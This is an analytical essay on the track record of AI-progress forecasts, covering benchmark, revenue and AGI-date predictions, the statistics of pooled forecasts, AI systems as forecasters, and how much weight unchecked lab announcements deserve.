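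A few people did expect the gold medal. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win one by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's site *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts his prediction as correct. Winning one bet is weak evidence of skill, because people can sensibly bet on an event they consider unlikely if the odds are good enough.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The superforecasters' problems were specific to AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

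The institute also compared the tournament's forecasts with two mechanical rules that were harder to beat than always saying 50%. One rule assumed nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual participants, on average, beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain. This pooled forecast probably beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

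The rules had some help from the choice of questions. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule would have got the olympiad completely wrong. Even so, anyone offered a pooled forecast should first ask what a simple extension of the trend would give. (In this tournament, short-range accuracy was also unrelated to people's long-range views on risk.)

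### What people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead. The research group Epoch AI published the results in a write-up it produced with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
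| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

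(Where the second column has two numbers, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the record.)

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought labs would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny.

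The FrontierMath result partly reflects when people made their forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast among people who answered before o3 was already out of date when 2025 began, because o3 scored 24%. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. The 40% in the table combines forecasts from both groups.

Forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected it to grow about 3.4-fold, from $4.7bn to $16bn. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4bn, and 3.4-fold growth from there would have given nearly $22bn. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between forecast and outcome. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than expected, by about 4.8-fold.

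The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a raise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. This gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. Forecasters had particularly underestimated how much models could help people with little training to make such weapons. Unlike most of the other questions, these depended on OpenAI's judgement, so people had to forecast both what the models could do and how OpenAI would rate them.

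The AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of AI experts. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Although the group expected rapid progress, it predicted only about half the actual revenue.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

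The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, were a more conventional group, and their benchmark forecasts were soon out of date. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed.

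The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers. That forecast was too low, but the score is too coarse to show by how much. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so the median doesn't show that some of them expected fast progress.

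LEAP's panelists also forecast FrontierMath scores, which allows a larger comparison. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, with several months' less information than the panel. Expecting the recent pace to continue evidently helped more than knowing more about AI in general.

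Other LEAP forecasts were low by smaller amounts. In spring 2026 the median expert expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but according to Todd the companies passed $100bn in July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

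The widest miss was in mathematics. The AI researchers' median forecast for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026, some 28 years earlier, and says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the researchers had assumed the same chance of a solution every year, their median would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, which is a bad miss but much less absurd than the 28-year gap makes it look.

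Other forecasters were cautious too. LEAP's experts put the chance at 60% by 2040, and Todd put it at 7% by December 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

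### How close was "AI 2027"?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. It predicted much faster progress than the other forecasts described so far, and it contained enough numbers to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, using a measure they call the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they took twice as long.

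For example, OpenAI was valued at $300bn when the scenario came out. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500bn in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which by this simple calculation is about one-third of the predicted pace. However, its revenue reached about $20bn by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18bn in the scenario.

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to 75% in a preliminary update in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70–90% in August. They also thought that most of the scenario's descriptions were on schedule, such as early AI agents being impressive but unreliable.

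The overall figure depends on several choices. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, so that a topic with many predictions doesn't dominate. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. On time horizons, progress was slightly faster than a central trajectory from the team's model but only 66% as fast as the curve in the original graph, which contained an error. Progress also appeared to be behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up research at the labs, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting point in early 2025, not because progress had stalled.

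The authors graded their own scenario, and their judgement calls could move the result by 20 percentage points. But they published each prediction and its grade, and their preferred method gave the least flattering of these averages.

If the 65% pace had continued, the events that "AI 2027" set in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its authors moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was smaller than that of many cautious forecasts, which predicted slower progress than occurred. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so they expected some delay.

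### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

Leaders of AI labs have an advantage over most forecasters because they see new models before the public does. One participant in two of the forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before its release. Lab leaders also have an incentive to predict rapid progress, because such predictions help to sell products and attract investors.

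AI labs' most closely examined prediction is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within 12 months.

If the prediction was about all programmers, it had not come true when the six months were up. The Information then asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough measure, but these estimates would have to be very wrong for the prediction to have been right.

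The prediction is easier to meet if it covers only Anthropic's own code. Even then, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the company had reached 90% seven months after the prediction. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of the company's coding product, was saying AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code (Fortune, 2026). That was ten months after Amodei spoke, well within Todd's threefold allowance, but the evidence is an employee's statement about the product he runs.

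The industry as a whole may have reached 90% soon afterwards. A year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI probably did write at least 90% of new lines of code. The blogger who wrote it had expected to laugh at the prediction, but he offered no measurement to support his conclusion. He also noticed that the percentage had come to mean something different, because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day while AI adds 900 lines for new projects, AI's share is 90% but the programmer is doing as much as before. Someone who took the prediction as a forecast about programmers' jobs could therefore call it wrong even if the percentage came true.

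Other leaders' predictions were further off. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The AI Forecast Ledger also marks both predictions as wrong. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad gold prediction came true.

One in five is not a fair estimate of how often such predictions succeed, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. The verdict can also depend on which test the site chooses. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. The site marked this wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth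 suggests his career advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software read scans better than radiologists did.

Todd's finding fits Amodei's prediction better than Musk's. "AI writes the code" is a specific ability that Anthropic was building and could observe, whereas "smarter than any human" covers everything people can do. Todd also has a stake in the answer, because evidence that the companies were nearly right would support his own position. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. In his favour, he published his own misses, including the 7% for mathematics, and judged that both LEAP forecasts he got wrong had been much too slow.

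His rule is also untested on longer predictions. Tripling six months adds only a year, but if the same multiple applied to a three-year prediction, it would add six years.

### Which kinds of question go wrong?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and Todd's account of his own errors suggests two reasons. First, many scores rise by a roughly constant multiple while they are still small. If the score on a benchmark takes six months to go from 2% to 4%, it may reach 8% six months later and pass 30% a year after that. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the next gain to be only two points. Second, in early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

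The same reasoning can overshoot near the top of the scale. Many forecasters expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% in 2025 because scores were rising steeply and labs were optimising for the benchmark. The best model scored 80.9%, even though Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one model.

By contrast, forecasters have overestimated how much attention AI would get. They expected more research papers before 2023 and more public concern in 2025 than there turned out to be. But they underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026, and most of them correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

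Decisions by governments and investors have been harder to predict than technology. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 of the annual report's graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting partial hits as half, that is 57%. For the reports up to 2024, the score was 75% on products, adoption and company behaviour, and lower on deals and government action. The forecasters grade themselves and give no probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether they were overconfident. Anyone forecasting when AI will be widely used has to predict government and investor decisions as well as the technology.

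Superforecasters have usually predicted the slowest AI progress. Domain experts have been somewhat closer to the truth, and AI enthusiasts closer still. We should be careful with that ranking because nearly all the evidence comes from years of unusually fast progress, when people who always expect fast progress will look skilled.

A safer correction is to compare a pooled benchmark forecast with the benchmark's recent trend extended forward, measuring growth in multiples while scores are low. If the panel's median is well below the trend and its members give no specific reason for a slowdown, the trend is more likely to be accurate, judging by results since 2021. Extending the trend can also fail, since no trend in MATH scores would have predicted the jump from 7% to 50% in 2022.

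## Does accuracy on short-range questions carry over to dates for AGI?

Nobody has shown that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to dates for AGI. The forecasts scored so far looked only a few years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned questions in 2019 with horizons of six months to more than six years, but Prieto could score only those with answers by June 2023, so none of the scored questions ran for five years. AGI may be decades away, and 80,000 Hours warns that people chosen for their skill at forecasting near-term current events may not be good at forecasting something so far off and so unlike the past.

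People still trust pooled forecasts of AGI dates, mostly because pooling has worked well on other questions. The mathematical explanation for that success also shows when pooling stops helping.

### Why pooling works

Suppose three people guess the year of an event that turns out to happen in 2030. They say 2026, 2032 and 2038. Their errors are −4, 2 and 8 years, so their squared errors are 16, 4 and 64, with an average of 28. The average guess is 2032, which has a squared error of only 4. The missing 24 is exactly the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from 2032 (36, 0 and 36). This always works:

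squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds however skilled the forecasters are. Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average forecast can still be less accurate than the best member's, and here it only ties with the person who said 2032. The equation holds exactly for averages but isn't guaranteed to hold for medians, though they usually behave similarly.

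Disagreement helps here because errors in opposite directions cancel. If all three people had said 2036, each would have had a squared error of 36, and so would their average forecast.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Let σ be the typical size of one forecaster's error, n the number of forecasters and ρ the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If ρ is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error. Then

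variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't depend on n at all. The square root of the whole is the standard error, the typical error of the pooled forecast. With σ at 10 years, it comes to:

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 7.4 years |
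| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3.2 years | 7.1 years |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is only as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 reduces the standard error by about four months.

This problem doesn't show in the crowd's answers, because people who share an error agree with one another, which makes their forecasts look more precise than they are. In the bottom right cell of the table, individual forecasts would typically scatter about 7 years around their average. A statistician who assumed they were independent would divide 7 by the square root of 1,000 and report a standard error of under three months, when the true figure is 7 years. Nobody can measure ρ for AGI dates, because that requires knowing the errors, but there are good reasons to think it is well above zero.

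Many forecasters rely on the same benchmarks, above all METR's time horizons, and read the same essays. In early December 2026, Metaculus listed the AI Futures Project's November update beside its "general AI" question as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Forecasters can also see the current median, except when a question has just opened. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a regular user of the site admits that they usually move towards the crowd when revising an old forecast.

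Self-selection adds another shared error. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 90% of survey respondents expected machines that beat people at every task by 2040. The same respondents' median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. But they may have joined the survey partly because they already held that view of 2040, so their good results on one-year questions don't show that it is right.

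### The direct test

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the only direct test so far, because its participants answered short-range questions and also estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100. Once 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long-range risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and the long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

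So an outsider can't settle the dispute about long-range risk by siding with whoever did better on the short-range questions, even though track records are the usual way to choose between forecasters. The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range. But the participants disagreed about the risks, so if skill had drawn forecasters toward the right answer, accuracy and risk estimates should have been correlated, provided the test could detect a correlation.

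The study may have been unable to detect a correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts. With only 38 questions, luck can have a large effect on accuracy scores, which weakens any correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest that would be significant with 169 people. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was also only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little difference to detect. And some questions were about hydrogen prices or carbon capture, which probably have little to do with insight into AI.

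The test also concerned risks rather than dates, and someone who expects AGI in 2030 may still think it will be safe. So far there is only weak evidence about dates. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's AI benchmarks, and they also expected AGI sooner. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at about 21%. But this compares only two groups on a few closely related questions.

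The Bostrom question will be scored in 2030, and a yes would favor the experts much more strongly than a no would favor the superforecasters. If Bostrom says yes, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did (9% against 1%). If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%). People who give low probabilities to early AGI can therefore be right for years without gaining much credibility over people who give somewhat higher ones.

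### Why distant questions get less effort

Forecasters who work hard on a question about next month soon find out whether the effort helped. They may wait much longer to find out on Metaculus's "general AI" question, which is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199.

Betting with real money doesn't solve the problem, because a payment decades away is worth little now. If savings earn 5% a year, someone who is certain that AGI will exist by the end of 2050 should pay only about 0.31 for a share that pays 1 then, so the price would badly understate their belief. Prices can also stay too high. If a share costs 0.10 and the event is practically impossible, a trader can bet against it for 0.90 and collect 1 after 24 years, but hardly anyone would tie up money for a return of about 0.4% a year. Traders who expect AGI to end in catastrophe have even less reason to bet on its arrival, since they may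 never be paid or be able to spend their winnings.

Unclear resolution criteria make this worse. If the platform may annul a question or settle it on a technicality, forecasters spend some of their effort predicting what the platform will do.

One remedy organisers have tried is a panel vote, which LEAP uses. A vote guarantees an answer but doesn't shorten the delay unless it is held early. Forecasters who expect experts to be slow to call anything AGI also have to give a later date than when they think AGI will arrive.

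Another approach is to score today's forecast against a later one. A 2026 forecast could be compared with a skilled panel's forecast in 2028, so forecasters would be paid within two years. If the later panel weighs the evidence well, this method rewards honesty, because forecasters' best guess of the panel's probability is their own current probability. But if the panel members share an error, the method rewards forecasters for making the same error. The result can also depend on when the scoring happens. Someone who predicted on Metaculus in February 2025 that general AI would come in 2033 would have looked three years too late at the time, almost exactly right in October 2025, and three years too late again by December 2026.

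Intermediate milestones are the most promising remedy, because reality settles them. The difficulty is getting from the milestone to AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2028. If it does, they think AGI by 2035 is 60% likely, and if it doesn't, 10%. Their overall probability of AGI by 2035 is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

Scoring the forecast in 2028 will test only the 40%. Most of the forecaster's long-range beliefs are in the 60% and the 10%, which will stay untested until 2035. Milestones have also misled people before. AI has won olympiad gold and solved a Millennium-rank problem, and experts still don't agree that AGI exists. Still, a forecaster who is surprised in the same direction by every milestone has reason to doubt the rest of their forecast.

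*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, recommends tournaments that keep strict scoring on short-range questions and try new methods on long-range ones. The 2022 tournament was an attempt at this. It rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

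### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

If no one can score a distant forecast yet, we can at least ask whether it changes in a sensible way. A rational forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

probability now = expected probability later

Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance today but expects, on average, to give it 40% next year. They already expect future evidence to support 40%, so they should say 40% now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to people who worry much more about AI each time they try a better model. If they had expected models to improve that much, seeing the improvement shouldn't have changed their minds.

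The rule limits the average revision, not the most likely one, so a long, steady fall in a forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives an example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If the first roll isn't a zero, it drops to 61%, then to 57% after another miss, and eventually to 0% if no zero comes up. Each day, a fall is nine times as likely as a rise, but a rise takes the chance all the way to 100%. The average forecast after the first roll is therefore still 65% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61%).

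The main analysis in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* uses about 1,000 yes-or-no Metaculus questions to test whether a rise in the forecast one day made a rise the next day more likely. Overall, forecasts tended to fall back slightly after a rise, probably because a few new users can move the median on a question with few forecasters. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of perhaps 0.1), but it was gone after two days. This suggests that Metaculus forecasts absorb daily news quickly. It doesn't show whether forecasters are slow to change their overall view of AI, because that would show up over years.

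### Metaculus's AGI dates since 2020

The site's two main AGI questions have moved a long way.

| When | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
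| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved nearly 40 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, and about 26 years of that shift happened in a single year. This seems to break the rule that forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Critics of the site have said that anyone watching could have seen where the crowd was heading, and that the crowd should have moved there at once.

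One reply is that the rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods lead to AGI in 2035 and a 60% chance that they fail, in which case AGI comes in 2070. The median is 2070. Experiments will soon show whether the methods work. If they do, the median will move to 2035, and if they don't, it will stay at 2070. The forecaster knows the median can only move earlier, but has made no mistake. Their probability of AGI by 2040 is 40% now and will become either 100% or 0%, with an expected value of 40%. Their mean date, 2056, also follows the rule.

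The median date can also move later even if the forecast was sound. If AGI has the same 5% chance of arriving every year, the median is always about 13 and a half years away, so each year without AGI makes the median date a year later.

To apply the rule properly, we have to follow the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI arriving by April 2030. In February 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave this a 50% chance. By June 2026 its estimate had fallen to roughly a third, if we interpolate between the quartiles the site displayed. By December 2026 it was back to 50%.

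The jump in 2022 and 2023 was much larger, but it is a single sample. The rule limits how often a rational crowd should make such a jump. For example, the crowd in spring 2022 might have given general AI a 15% chance of arriving by October 2031. (The records above don't include the real figure, but it must have been under 50%.) A year later it was 50%. When a rational forecaster reaches 50%, the event should happen half the time. If forecasters who started at 15% reached 50% more than 30% of the time, the event would happen more than 15% of the time, and their starting figure would have been too low. So a perfectly rational crowd can make a jump like this up to 30% of the time. From a starting point of 5%, the limit would be 10%. Neither is rare enough to show bias. It would also be wrong to count every small revision along the way as a separate failure, since most of them were responses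 to the same surprise about language models.

The crowd also changed. The number of people forecasting weakly general AI rose from about 20 in 2020 to 747 in 2023, according to The Decoder, and more than 1,800 have now answered. The rule applies to one person's beliefs over time, so newcomers can disagree with earlier forecasters without breaking it.

That makes individual forecasters' revisions more informative, and these have gone in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Several other well-known forecasters did the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland, moving their dates later and then earlier. These reversals count against the idea that everyone is moving slowly towards an obvious answer, but they don't prove good judgement, because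 someone who overreacts to every new model will also go back and forth.

Extrapolating the drift would have been a poor strategy. In 2023 one forum user fitted a straight line to the history of the "general AI" median to find when the predicted date would match the current date. The line gave October 2025, or 31 October 2023 when fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards. That spring, the crowd's median date for weakly general AI was January 2026, which has also passed without the question resolving. If the 2020 forecasts were too late, at least one of the 2023 forecasts may have been too early, although the question requires a public demonstration as well as a capable system.

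The fact that the forecast date used to fall quickly is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, and it is no reason to move the current date earlier. Errors on benchmark questions are better evidence because those questions have known answers, but we can't use them to work out how many years earlier the AGI date should be.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions are about data series such as share prices and interest rates, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into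 smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had itself warned that the comparison was growing less reliable. Good Judgment also pointed out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026) tested this more widely in *The Copier Line*. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark by August clearly beat the market price they had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's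 system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This puts the best AI and the best humans level again, but it suggests that much of the skill of both lies in not making an already accurate price worse.

Metaculus avoids the old-baseline problem by having bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 contest were still human. The larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points, because the weak bots added more error than useful disagreement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five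 of the top ten places in the site's open tournament in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that the models couldn't compete.

We can't simply rely on such a system for the date of AGI, because its record, like that of human forecasters, comes from questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench, for example, adds a new entry to its main leaderboard after 50 days. Where AI forecasters have faced questions about AI itself, they have made the familiar mistake of underestimating its progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one that September, by Todd's dating.

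When the institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they were also worse at conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. This matters for AGI dates because any forecast based on intermediate milestones depends on conditional probabilities.

AI forecasters can also share the same errors, because they were trained on much the same text, search the same web and can look up the Metaculus median before answering. If ten of them agree on 2031, that may be little more evidence than a single forecast, and they may have taken the date from the human crowd.

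AI offers a new way to test long-range forecasting skill. A model trained only on text from before 2015 could answer thousands of ten-year questions whose outcomes we already know. The training text would have to exclude anything written later, because models that have seen the answers can't reliably ignore them when told to. The test would show whether accuracy at one year predicts accuracy at ten years on ordinary questions. A tournament of human forecasters would take ten years to show this.

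## How much should a lab's announcement count before anyone has checked it?

An unchecked announcement is strong evidence if labs rarely make false claims of that kind, and weak evidence if a lab could nearly always find something similar to announce. Both of these matter much more than how confident the lab sounds.

Suppose a lab announces a training method that makes its models much better at chemistry. Before the announcement, an informed outsider thought there was a 10% chance that the lab had such a method, or odds of 1 to 9. The lab had a 90% chance of announcing the method if it had one, and a 10% chance of making the same announcement if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become even, and the outsider should now give the claim a 50% chance.

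The 10% chance of a false announcement is the hardest number to estimate. A lab can mislead people by inventing a result, making an honest mistake, reporting only the best of many results, or describing a true result too broadly. Some of these happen much more often than others, and some do much more damage to a lab if outsiders find out.

### How announcements go wrong

Leading labs probably rarely invent results, because many employees would know, outsiders can soon test most released models, and being caught inventing results would do the most damage. The closest public case involved Meta's Llama 4 models in 2025. Critics accused Meta of publishing scores from an internal version, and Meta denied boosting its results. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used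 different models for different benchmarks. If so, every score may have been real even though no single model produced all of them.

Honest mistakes are more common, especially in research, where even the lab may not know whether a result is right or new. In 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reports that the model had only found known results in the literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but that meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Weil's post disappeared, and the head of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. That was a fairly small penalty, though the mistake also came to light quickly.

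Selective reporting is common because it doesn't require anyone to say anything false. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it included a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Anyone who read the disclaimer carefully would know that the scores were best cases.

Readers often have no such warning. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that normally means people prefer a model's answers about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered several private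 versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even if the versions were identical.

Labs also describe true results too broadly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold (the software around the model) but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. A comparison that spread online put the 99.9% next to the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard scaffold. With that scaffold for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. All three scores were real, but OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare that the AGI era had begun. The organisation behind the benchmark published both of Astra's scores on launch day and said it was not claiming that the system was AGI.

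The most likely problem with a lab's announcement is that the result is real but means less than it appears to. Readers can judge it better by splitting it into a narrow claim ("this system got this score in this test setup") and a broad one ("this model is as good as people"). The narrow claim may deserve 95% confidence even when the broad one deserves 20%.

### The best of twenty attempts

Suppose the lab in the chemistry example tried 20 versions of its method. If none of them really works, each still has a 5% chance of producing a striking result by luck, and the lab reports only a success. The chance that it will have at least one false success to report is

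1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

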